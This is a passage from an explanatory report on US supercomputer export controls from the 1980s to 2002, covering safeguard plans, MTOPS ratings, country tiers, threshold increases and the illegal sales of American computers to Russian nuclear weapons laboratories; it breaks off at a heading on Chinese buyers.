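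The behaviour of India's nuclear establishment is better evidence, because it was making its own choices. The United States had barred nuclear and space researchers from using the Cray, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory, built its own parallel computer. A defence research group did the same. In 1996 the head of Bhabha's computer division said that the laboratory had long planned to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, because its own machines would have to be modified to run them. American controls had apparently made some of the work slower or more awkward for at least several years.

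Opponents of the Bangalore sale considered the outcome a success. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project argued that the policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, said that the U.S. government had in effect created a competitor. She said Cray's computers were better, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at having to give up control over how it used them.

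Milhollin was right that the policy imposed a burden, but it failed in its other aim of keeping supercomputer use visible. Nobody outside India had a right to inspect a PARAM or the machine at Bhabha. Weapons designers had most reason to avoid the weather centre's Cray, because American personnel could watch it. The safeguards may have limited that computer to peaceful work while revealing nothing about what India was calculating elsewhere.

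### The security safeguard plan, clause by clause

Monitored sales usually relied on a security safeguard plan. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the standard version for buyers in Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The wording dates from after April 2006, so it is not what India signed in 1987. A companion page, BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, shows the plan filled in for an imaginary company in Atlantis that wants a 16-processor server for underwater weather forecasting.

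The buyer begins by promising to use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved. The plan then lists forbidden ones:

- national security work that the exporting country's government has not authorised
- designing, developing, making or using a nuclear explosive device or its specially designed parts
- the same work on rockets or unmanned aircraft that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
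- work on nuclear fuel facilities or heavy water plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- work on any facility for producing chemical or biological weapons

The last two items differ from the nuclear weapons clause. The plan forbids designing a nuclear explosive, but for biological weapons it mentions only the facility that would produce them. Someone who used the computer to design a toxin would normally still break the opening promise, because BIS would not have approved that activity. But the drafters seem to have thought of biological weapons as made in factories rather than designed on computers.

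Under the next clauses, the buyer may not re-export the machine, or pass it to anyone else in the same country, without written permission. The buyer also may not upgrade it or combine it with other equipment in a way that raises its rated performance. The machine must stay in a secure building, under guard against theft and unauthorised entry.

The plan covers access in the most detail. The computer has to run software that admits only authorised people, detects attempted break-ins, limits each person's usage and records what they do. Security personnel decide which users are acceptable, supervise new accounts and change passwords at unpredictable intervals. They also have to maintain a system for monitoring the computer's security around the clock. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria may use the computer only if the US government agrees first.

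Remote computational access needs permission from BIS. "Computational access" means the ability to create, load or run a program. A physicist who sends in code over a network has it, but a bank clerk in another city who enters transactions into an approved program does not. If BIS permits remote access, the buyer must keep a record of all users.

Two clauses require security personnel to monitor what people run. They inspect any program "as necessary" to see whether it conforms to the licence, and remove it if it does not. They also check the usage logs to the extent necessary and keep them for at least two years.

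Finally, the buyer agrees to report any actual or suspected security breach to the exporter's representatives immediately, and to cooperate with checks after delivery. American officials may inspect the site on short notice, analyse the software, compare current and old logs with the approved uses, and check whether each user is acceptable.

The buyer's own staff do most of these tasks day to day, including reading the logs and deciding whether a program is allowed, although the plan gives the American government the right to inspect. This could catch a rogue employee if the buyer's management is honest. But if the buyer's government wants the computer for weapons work, detecting this depends largely on whether American inspectors come and what they can recognise.

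### How the older rules differed

The regulation before this plan had a longer and more intrusive set of conditions. A 2001 text of the Export Administration Regulations' *Part 742* lists 36 possible safeguards, and officials chose which ones to impose on each sale.

| Subject | Conditions available in 2001 | Standard plan after April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Check daily, keep for at least one year | Check as far as necessary, keep for at least two years |
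| Programs | Certify each one before it can use the full computer | Inspect as necessary |
| Exporter's staff | On site or readily available, and responsible for all maintenance | No permanent role |
| Independent audit | Every quarter, at the buyer's expense | None |
| Physical inspection | On short notice, at least once a year | On short notice, with no set frequency |

The most ambitious conditions divided the computer's work into two modes. In development mode, users could write and change programs but had only limited use of the machine. To use its full power, they had to move a program into production mode, and the security personnel and the exporter's representatives had to certify it first. After that, users could not change the program without new approval. The computer would also record how each production job behaved so that the supervisors could build a statistical profile of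 it.

Supervisors could halt a run in progress and examine its output. A university might have to set up a panel of experts from each department to review every request to use the computer. Users needed permission from Washington to exceed a monthly allowance of processing time. Only the exporter's representatives could access the operating system's source code.

This was a serious attempt to monitor computation, but it required a lot of labour and depended on the manufacturer having staff near the machine. In 2001 the regulation exempted most computers used only for banking, insurance, reservations or similar commercial work from the full set of conditions. These buyers were easier to trust with less supervision because their computers did a narrow job.

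Officials did not impose all of the older conditions every time, so the later plan was less of a retreat than the comparison suggests. A standard plan already existed before the rules changed. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from 2004, says that about 90 per cent of licences for Tier 3 countries used it. Universities and military buyers usually faced more conditions. Their own government had to certify the plan and hand it to an official at the American embassy, and the exporter could not handle the signed document. If outsiders could run programs remotely, someone at each remote site might have to sign too.

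BIS's *Part 748*, as it stood in May 2026, still requires anyone applying for a licence to send a high-performance computer to Tier 3, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to enclose a safeguard plan signed by the end user. The same applies to parts that upgrade a computer already there. Under the older rules, exporters waited for instructions before submitting a plan. Because the requirement is tied to a licence, it normally doesn't cover computers that can be exported without one or that a country builds for itself.

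### Recognising a forbidden program

All these versions of the plan assume that an inspector can tell a forbidden calculation from a permitted one. The difficulty became clear in November 1994, when the United States approved the sale of a 5,225 MTOPS Cray to a computing centre shared by Israel's leading universities. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes months of argument among five agencies. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at first opposed the sale, Commerce and State supported it, and the National Security Council made the final decision.

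Cray said its staff would have access to the computer at all times, but would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. Technical committees would oversee Israel's promise not to misuse the computer. A company spokesman said the US government would know about any large calculation that seemed suspicious and could ask the Israeli government for a copy.

An American official who opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". The agreement let the universities design aircraft on the machine, and he argued that experts would find it almost impossible to tell an aircraft's airflow calculations from a missile's. Even an expert who suspected a missile might not be certain enough to support a diplomatic protest.

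He was arguing a case, but his technical point is strong. A program that calculates airflow can be legitimate even when the shape a user enters into it is forbidden, so certifying the program is not enough. The inspector also has to look at the input data, which the 2001 regulation allowed for. But the inspector must know enough about missiles to recognise one from a set of numbers, and the manufacturer's engineers were hired to understand computers.

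A supercomputer is harder to monitor when it has more permitted uses. An inspector at a weather centre can question any program that does not forecast the weather, but university researchers constantly run unfamiliar programs, and many legitimate ones resemble weapons work.

The Energy Department eventually changed its vote to support the large Cray but opposed smaller computers for individual universities, on the grounds that someone working on a bomb would run less risk of detection on a small in-house machine. Cray expected that people with military secrets would not want to expose their data and software on an open network. Both arguments depend on monitoring as a deterrent, which does not require inspectors to recognise every bad program, only that users think they might. But a deterred user may go elsewhere, and in November the United States approved smaller machines for the universities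 too.

Remote monitoring might have reduced the need for people on site. In December 2000 GAO described a proposal, by then several years old, to fit exported computers with a monitoring device that would send information back to the United States. GAO asked officials at the Energy Department and the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, along with computer company representatives, about the proposal's limits.

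They said remote monitoring would need the buyer's cooperation and that collecting and sending the data might take too many resources. Legitimate customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. Some officials warned that a user left alone with the device could tamper with it without the American government knowing. Most important, remote monitoring could not show which application the computer was running or what its owner was using it for.

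GAO did not test the idea, and these were opinions about a system that nobody had built for this purpose and that would observe a computer from outside. The older safeguard plans gave inspectors far more, including source code, input data and the right to question users. The opinions still matter because the three laboratories designed or maintained American nuclear weapons, and their staff knew what a weapons code looked like when it ran. If they doubted that remote signals could identify one, a monitoring device would not replace inspectors.

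### A closed site and a higher threshold

A plan also needs a buyer who will let inspectors in. In 1995 Cray applied to sell a 2,625 MTOPS computer to Israel's Ministry of Defense for a secret military site. According to *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, in the Wisconsin Project's Risk Report, the Israeli intelligence services wanted the computer for making and breaking codes, and the US Defense Department supplied money for the purchase.

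Experts from five federal agencies rejected the application in October 1995 because nobody could verify how the computer was used once it was there. Cray's own representative said the machine was "going into a black hole". One official explained that the policy was to refuse a sale to a country of proliferation concern if safeguards were impossible and the computer was not part of a programme between the two governments.

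Late that year the government changed its export policy so that computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers. They therefore no longer needed a security plan, the requirement that had made the sale impossible. Officials then approved the sale, although American personnel still could not enter the site. According to GAO, the new rules still required a licence to sell a computer of this speed to a military buyer in a Tier 3 country.

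The computer and the site were the same in both decisions. The experts had applied the safeguard rule as intended, which led to a refusal. The higher threshold then exempted the kind of sale the rule had blocked. The sale may have been harmless, and the proposed code-breaking use was plausible. But if officials had reason in October to worry that someone might use the machine to design nuclear weapons or missiles, they had no new evidence to dispel that worry.

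The same shift affected many more sales. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. Since a safeguard plan is a condition of a licence, far fewer buyers could have signed one.

### Whether a plan ever caught anyone

There appears to be no public case of a safeguard plan exposing a weapons calculation. The closest case is that of the Indian engineers, whom staff turned away from a monitored computer before they ran anything.

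The closest thing to a detected violation came from a different kind of check, in which the Commerce Department visited some exported computers after delivery. By 1999 it had completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers it was required to verify from fiscal year 1998, and it reported nothing wrong with any of them. But GAO noted that another check, still unfinished, had found that two computers might have been diverted to a military user. That finding concerned who had the computers, rather than a program in their logs. GAO made the same distinction in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000, warning that such visits, as officials traditionally carried them out, "do not verify computer end use".

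The lack of a known violation is weak evidence for or against the monitoring. Buyers may have obeyed the plans, or weapons designers may have moved their work to unmonitored machines, as India's designers could. Inspectors may also have missed violations, or found some that were never made public, because the government normally keeps information from licence applications confidential.

If an inspector found a violation, the United States had few ways to respond. The computer was already in the buyer's country, and Cray admitted that it could not switch off the one in Israel. The Export Administration Regulations suggested suspending the licence, withholding spare parts that had not yet shipped or refusing further licences. These measures were a serious threat to the owner of a 1980s Cray, who needed the manufacturer to keep it running, but they mattered much less to the owner of a PARAM,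 who could buy parts from ordinary suppliers.

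## The performance threshold and the country tiers of the 1990s

Whether a sale needed a licence, and so a safeguard plan, depended mostly on the performance threshold for the buyer's country. US officials raised the threshold for countries such as China and India from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002, almost a thousandfold. They could justify a threshold by citing the weapons work that computers above it would make possible, or by arguing that the buyer could get computers below it anyway. Over the decade they relied increasingly on the second argument.

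### How a computer got its MTOPS rating

At first, supercomputer controls followed no published formula. Under their 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers, controlled those by name, and added new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary because the terms were secret. Commerce's first public definition of a supercomputer, proposed in 1988, set the limit at the theoretical peak performance of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine.

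In June 1990, CoCom adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in MTOPS. An exporter could calculate the rating from the hardware's specifications without running a program, and the same formula covered desktop machines and supercomputers.

A technical note in the Export Administration Regulations set out the calculation. The exporter began with each computing element, the smallest unit that produces an arithmetic or logical result, and found the rate R at which it worked, in millions of operations per second. The exporter then adjusted that rate for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element handles:

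TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

For 64-bit numbers the factor in brackets is exactly 1, and for 32-bit numbers it is 2/3. Longer numbers carry more digits, which keeps rounding errors smaller in a long calculation. Finally, the exporter added up the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ

The fastest element counts in full. If the elements share memory, each of the others counts for three-quarters of its rating (C = 0.75), because processors working together lose some time to coordination. If the elements have separate memories, C can be lower, depending on the speed of the links between them and the number of elements.

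In November 1999, GAO published Intel's estimate of 12,251 MTOPS for a server with eight Pentium III Xeon processors running at 750 megahertz. The formula gives almost the same rating if each processor counts as two computing elements and each element produces two 32-bit results per clock cycle. The first element then rates 750 × 2 × 2/3 = 1,000 MTOPS, and each additional element adds 750. A single processor therefore rates 1,750 MTOPS, and the full server, with sixteen elements, rates 1,000 + (15 × 750) = 12,250 MTOPS.

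The rating measures the hardware's theoretical performance. In December 1997, according to GAO, specialists from government, industry and universities compared calculated ratings with the performance of delivered computers and found that they differed by up to a factor of two. A computer just below a threshold could therefore be more useful for a given job than one above it.

### The four tiers of January 1996

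Rules from 1992 had already sorted countries into five groups according to the safeguards a buyer had to accept. President Clinton announced a simpler policy in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It put countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | When an export needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never, on grounds of performance |
| 2 | Countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
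| 3 | About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | From 2,000 MTOPS for military users and others of proliferation concern; above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users |
| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea | The rules essentially prohibited exports |

According to GAO, officials assigned each country to a tier based on six criteria: any weapons programmes of concern, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, how well it enforced its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions against it, and its licensing history. Most of these criteria concern the country's intentions and reliability, and none directly measures how much a faster computer would help its weapons designers.

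The United States still had to settle the change with Japan. American manufacturers complained that Japan was delaying a new agreement because it wanted to protect its own firms from stronger American competition. In December 1995 a Commerce Department official said the talks had ended successfully. But Odessey reported in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (1995) that officials would not say whether Japan had agreed to write the American policy into the arrangement.

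For computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the two levels in tier 3 made the licence requirement depend on the buyer. An exporter could sell one to a university in Beijing without a licence, but not to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The new rules left the exporter to determine which kind of buyer it had. GAO pointed out that this could be very difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Congress returned part of that responsibility to the government in late 1997, after the disclosure that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories.

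### Seven increases in eight years

The table shows the thresholds over time for the countries that became tier 3. The figures up to 1994 are from Goodman and colleagues, and the later ones are from GAO. The first two rows predate the tiers and give the level at which the United States and Japan treated a computer as a supercomputer.

| Date of change | Military users (MTOPS) | Civilian users (MTOPS) |
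|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (from January 2000) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 12,500 figure for February 2000 is the level at which exporters had to notify Commerce before a sale. In the July 1999 change, the notification level and the military level were the same.

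Commerce raised the threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994, though accounts of the early 1990s sometimes give the new figure as 2,000. A Clinton administration committee on trade promotion had proposed 2,000 in September 1993, but Japan had to agree, and the negotiators settled on 1,500 that December. In 1996, 2,000 became the level for military users in tier 3, which probably adds to the confusion.

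The civilian threshold rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a factor of about 27. On average, it doubled every 15 months. But officials kept it at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, until they raised it to 12,300 in July 1999. Over the next two and a half years it rose more than fifteenfold, doubling about every eight months.

Faster chips explain only part of the increase over that second stretch. In July 1999 officials set the thresholds just above the expected ratings of servers with four and eight Pentium processors, including the one in the example. By the end of 2001 their reference machine was a server with 32 of Intel's newer Itanium processors. The threshold per processor rose from about 1,540 MTOPS for the eight-processor server in 1999 to 5,940 in 2002, slightly less than a fourfold increase. The other factor of four came from treating a server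 with 32 processors, rather than eight, as an ordinary commercial product.

The tier 2 threshold rose too, from 10,000 MTOPS to 20,000 in July 1999 and 45,000 in August 2000. By August 2002 tier 2 countries could buy any computer without a licence.

### The Stanford test

The 1995 Stanford study was a key factor in the decision to create the tiers. Goodman and colleagues wanted to choose thresholds by a method that others could repeat and check. They derived two numbers from the three premises behind computer controls, which concern important uses, capable countries and controllable machines.

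The lower bound is the performance that buyers can get whatever governments do. It is the rating of the fastest computer whose movements nobody can effectively control, or of the fastest one that countries of concern already have outside the controls, whichever is higher. The upper bound is the rating required by the least demanding important military application that cannot run on a computer at the lower bound. A threshold makes sense only between the two. If every important weapons use runs adequately on computers that buyers can get anyway, the controls cannot prevent any of those uses.

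To estimate the lower bound, the researchers looked at what makes a computer hard to track. Small machines are easier to move than large ones. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen units, but probably not tens of thousands, and loses track of many if dealers handle the sales. Old machines pass to new owners when their first owners replace them. Machines that customers can upgrade themselves are a particular problem, because manufacturers had relied on their service engineers to informally monitor what customers were doing.

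The Silicon Graphics Challenge had most of these features. A buyer could get a small version, below the threshold, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards without the manufacturer's help. The company had installed several thousand cabinets and was confident it knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each now contained. Goodman and colleagues judged that a machine like this became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed.

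On that basis they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Computers built in Russia, China and India no longer affected the estimate much. Engineers there could once outdo the Western machines that export controls could not restrict by linking many modest processors. By 1995 Western workstation companies were doing the same with better chips, and the performance of their multiprocessor machines had risen about a hundredfold in three years.

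For the upper bound, the researchers asked people who did military computing to name the smallest machine on which they could usefully do a job, then looked up its rating. Whether a machine was useful often depended on how quickly it produced results. Aircraft designers work much better with overnight results, and breaking a code may be worthless if it takes more than a day. The minimum could also be much lower than what people actually used. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, could have managed without a supercomputer.

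The study found a group of research and development applications that needed about 7,000 MTOPS or more. Another group, for military operations, began at around 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. The usable range for a threshold in 1995 was therefore from 4,000 or 5,000 up to 7,000 MTOPS. The researchers advised the government to choose a figure near either end, depending on how cautious it wanted to be about the applications in between.

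The range was likely to close. The computing needed for a fixed problem never goes up, and it tends to fall as programs improve. Meanwhile, the fastest uncontrollable computer keeps improving and eventually exceeds the requirement. Controls could stay useful in the long run only if new, more demanding military applications kept appearing. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable machines or would be able to by the end of the decade.

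They recommended a review at least every twelve months. After the January 1996 change, the government left the thresholds alone until July 1999.

### How nuclear weapons work fared under the test

The 1995 researchers were unsure whether the newer applications they examined justified controls as strongly as nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and the hunt for Soviet submarines had during the Cold War.

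According to estimates from the late 1990s, a simple first nuclear weapon needed only a personal computer, which was far below the test's lower bound. The Energy Department identified computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS as ones that might help India and Pakistan, but the Stanford study had judged those computers uncontrollable three years earlier. The Cox committee's range for two-dimensional warhead modelling was 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS. Part of that range was controllable in 1995, but none of it was by 2000 if the Stanford forecast was right.

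That left three-dimensional modelling, which the Cox committee estimated would need a million MTOPS or more. This was well above every threshold in the table, so a rule about individual machines could still have prevented the sale of a suitable computer. But such a computer was most useful to states that already had advanced warheads and test data, chiefly China and Russia. A computer at the 2002 threshold could also do the same calculation in a little over five times as long, if it had enough memory.

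The thresholds of the late 1990s were therefore poorly suited to stopping new nuclear states. They could at best slow down an existing one.

The 1998 successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about military computing in general. It found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The study identified many military applications, but had trouble finding one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a computer governments could still control. It also suggested rating each computer at the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it, which would have dealt with the problem of machines sold partly filled and expanded later.

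### How well the Stanford figures held up

GAO criticised the 1995 study severely. It found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the claim that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The researchers had argued that the cost of tracking these computers was no longer tolerable, but had not estimated it. They were also vague about when a product becomes too common to track, since company estimates ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. The government had also asked them to assess how well countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes, but they did not. Seymour Goodman, the principal author, said the government did not collect enough information for them to do so.

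These are fair criticisms of a study that took about three months and had a large effect on policy. The researchers themselves had called controllability partly subjective, but their general market forecast was sound. By October 1999, Motorola and AMD were selling single processors rated at 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, an ordinary desktop machine built around one of them counted as a high-performance computer and needed a licence for export to a Chinese military buyer.

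The government had not followed the study consistently either. Its civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS was at the top of the recommended range, but its military threshold of 2,000 was well below the level the researchers considered controllable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the military threshold. They may have wanted to be able to refuse a known weapons laboratory even if it could probably get a similar computer elsewhere. That would have been a reasonable policy, but the study tested a different one.

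### The case for raising the thresholds

The government's best argument for raising the threshold was the spread of mass-market chips. When BIS explained the 1999 increase, it cited forecasts that computers with the 1995 rating of 2,000 MTOPS would soon be available in the tens of thousands. No licensing office could track that many machines. In *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of its annual report on export controls, the Commerce Department wrote that enforcement raised no particular concerns while a few companies made small numbers of expensive computers, but became increasingly difficult once many suppliers were selling cheap ones.

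Officials therefore tried to set thresholds slightly above the next generation of ordinary products. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they chose a threshold of 28,000. They also began reviewing the levels every six months.

Sales were the other consideration. China was the main market in tier 3, accounting for 1,924 of the 4,092 high-performance computers that the United States approved for export to the tier between November 1997 and August 1999. Sun Microsystems complained about the controls even in tier 2, where the government approved most applications after long delays and with complicated restrictions on use. Sun said this made American companies look like unreliable suppliers.

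The licensing figures partly support the complaint. In fiscal year 2000 Commerce approved 247 licences for high-performance computers, worth $259.6 million, and denied five, worth $2.9 million. It returned another 140 applications without a decision. So the delays fell mostly on sales the government was willing to allow. The licences may still have been useful, because an approved sale could come with a safeguard plan, and some buyers may never have applied.

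In its July 1999 report to Congress, the White House also argued that failing to adjust the controls would harm American computer companies and their ability to make products with military uses.

### The dispute over foreign availability

The weakest part of the government's case was its suggestion that foreign companies would supply what American ones could not. In 1998 GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market outside the United States. Only three Japanese firms competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3. A German company had sold a few machines there. American exporters could not name any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival.

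The tier 3 countries could not easily make their own high-performance computers either. American officials thought that India's PARAM reached about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test one. They believed that Chinese-made machines started at about 2,500 MTOPS, but they had not confirmed a Chinese claim that the latest reached 13,000. One Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

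Commerce replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in open, global markets. The two disagreed partly because they defined the term differently. GAO counted computers from non-American sources, while Commerce considered any way a buyer could get a machine, including the resale of American ones. German and Japanese officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on American computers that had arrived without a licence. A machine could therefore go freely to a tier 1 country, whose government would not stop the owner from re-exporting it. GAO could not establish whether this had happened.

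Commerce's wider definition of foreign availability is better for judging whether a control will work, because a weapons laboratory can use a computer wherever it was made, while GAO's is better for judging whether American companies will lose business. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then part of the US government, noticed that under the wider definition the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Each time controls were relaxed, more computers went into circulation, and their availability could then be used to justify relaxing controls again.

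The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on thin evidence. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for a change in August 2001. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, that China was the important long-term customer, and that foreign firms would win the sales if the threshold stayed the same. In December the President's report to Congress named ten companies as sources of such servers, five of them foreign or partly foreign.

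GAO contacted all ten companies. As of May 2002, only Unisys, an American company, was making such a computer. Others planned to do so in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce had not done a formal study of foreign availability because, officials said, industry had made its case informally.

The United States also raised this threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2000 the members had adopted an American proposal to raise their common level to 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials worried that it would now be harder to reach consensus on other controls, but the department defended the increase, arguing that buyers could link smaller computers together.

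### The missing assessment of military use

After the 1997 disclosures, Congress passed a law requiring the President to justify each increase in the threshold. Each justification had to address the availability of the computers abroad, all their potential uses of military significance, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed the justifications and found all of them inadequate.

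In July 1999 the White House described military uses in general terms but did not assess how they would affect American security. It conceded that computers at all performance levels had important military applications. The new thresholds rested entirely on the claim that computers below them were too common to control.

The August 2000 justification was more specific but less complete. The 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO could find only 22 of them in the President's report. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was releasing to civilian buyers in tier 3. Officials at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who wrote the part on military uses, drew on three of the study's ten categories. They told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review.

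The Defense Department answered that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that it had only meant to give examples. The 1998 study recorded the machines on which people had run each application and warned that a slower machine might also run it. The Stanford test depends on the minimum performance an application needs, so neither 22 nor 172 examples can show where a threshold should be.

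The more serious gap was in what the government knew about the buyers. The 1998 study describes asking the American national security agencies which countries could make productive use of high-performance computers, and for which applications. It reports that the inquiry "received few answers" and concludes that the government was not collecting such intelligence systematically. The White House nevertheless reported to Congress in 2000 that there was little danger of most tier 2 and tier 3 countries putting these computers to military use. That may have been true, but the report also acknowledged that Russia and China had the necessary expertise, and it did not discuss India, where GAO had identified organisations that used high-performance computers for military work.

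GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department assess how particular countries used these computers and how that affected American security. The department had not done so by the end of 2000. In 2002 GAO found that the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS threshold also lacked this assessment.

Nuclear weapons were the one exception, because the Energy Department did study what the computers could do for particular countries. It finished in June 1998, two and a half years too late to inform the 1996 thresholds. Scientists at the department's laboratories had gathered relevant information before then, but Commerce said officials did not use it when they set the levels. The study was available when the White House justified the next increase in July 1999, but GAO noted that the President's report did not cite it.

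## American computers at Russian and Chinese weapons sites

American computers had reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories by the time the Energy Department finished its study in June 1998. The US government had refused to license sales of this kind, and American officials were surprised when the Russian minister in charge of the laboratories announced that he had the machines anyway. Congress responded with a law that required exporters to give notice of such sales and officials to visit the computers afterwards.

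### Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) wanted American supercomputers for its weapons laboratories. Russian officials argued that under the test ban they needed the machines to keep existing warheads safe and reliable, while American critics feared the laboratories would use them to design new warheads. Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for export licences. In October 1996 Representative Duncan Hunter said he was "astounded and dismayed" that the administration was even considering Hewlett-Packard's request. Johnston quotes a senior American official who called the laboratories "the worst places in Russia to send a supercomputer". The administration rejected both applications.

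Silicon Graphics, a Californian company that had just bought Cray Research, did not apply for an export licence. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), now the Bureau of Industry and Security, charged that the company shipped Power Challenge servers to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996 and memory upgrades the following January. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*, two of the four servers had eight processors and two had four, but the laboratory could expand each one to about 4,400 MTOPS by adding processors that needed no licence. The limit for a military buyer in Russia was then 2,000 MTOPS. Johnston cites a GAO estimate that the four machines linked together would reach 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000.

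Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, made the sale public. He said the computers were for Chelyabinsk-70 and boasted that they were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. Johnston dates the announcement to February 1997, but January is more likely, because Silicon Graphics sent the Commerce Department a memorandum about the machines on 15 January. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* quotes from the memorandum.

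In a public statement that February, Silicon Graphics (1997) said that the buyer, the Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, had promised to use the computers to model radioactive water pollution, model the atmosphere and study the safety of nuclear power plants. The company's chairman, Edward McCracken, took responsibility for "not asking the right questions prior to the sale".

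The institute and Chelyabinsk-70 are the same place. Johnston reports that a 1995 Commerce Department directory of Russian military facilities, written for exporters, listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility. The institute's own website also described its work on nuclear explosives. Hewlett-Packard's export manager told the Wisconsin Project that his company would have applied for a licence to sell to that type of buyer. Silicon Graphics could have quickly found out what its customer did, even if the company was as naive as McCracken later claimed.

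IBM's Russian subsidiary knew that its customer was Arzamas-16. In early 1995 it began negotiating with a Russian company acting for the laboratory, and in February 1996 IBM applied for a licence to sell the laboratory an RS/6000 computer. IBM planned to ship the computer from Germany, so it also needed permission from the German government, which refused in May.

That month the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the first company, about a network of RS/6000 computers. The Justice Department described what followed in a statement reproduced in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). The subsidiary arranged for Arzamas-16 staff to see a similar network running at a Japanese government facility. It then sold Ofort sixteen computers, with high-speed switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million. A truck carried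 them from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in early October 1996. In mid-October, the Commerce Department told IBM it would not grant the original application.

An employee of the subsidiary helped install the computers in November. A seventeenth computer, worth about $600,000 with its accessories, left the Netherlands for the laboratory in February 1997, probably after Mikhailov's announcement. The subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), and prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong.

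It is unclear how much the computers helped Russia's weapons designers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* says observers believed the IBM machines could reach 10,000 MTOPS. In May 2000 testimony, GAO listed nuclear blast simulation among the jobs that used computers of about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, so each laboratory may have acquired roughly enough computing power for the bottom of that range. The prosecutor in the IBM case said any computer was valuable to the Russians because their technology was so far behind. But John Pike, a defence analyst, told Miller that the IBM machines were nowhere near the top of the range. The Energy Department also expected computers to add less to Russia's weapons programme than to China's.

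Russian officials said they had acquired the IBM computers legally and declined to return them. They also claimed that American negotiators had promised Russia access to supercomputers if it signed the test ban treaty, which the Clinton administration denied. The weapons laboratory had almost three years to use the sixteen computers before the two governments announced a compromise in September 1999, under which the machines had moved to a civilian "open computing center" in the same town, Sarov.

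### Chinese buyers

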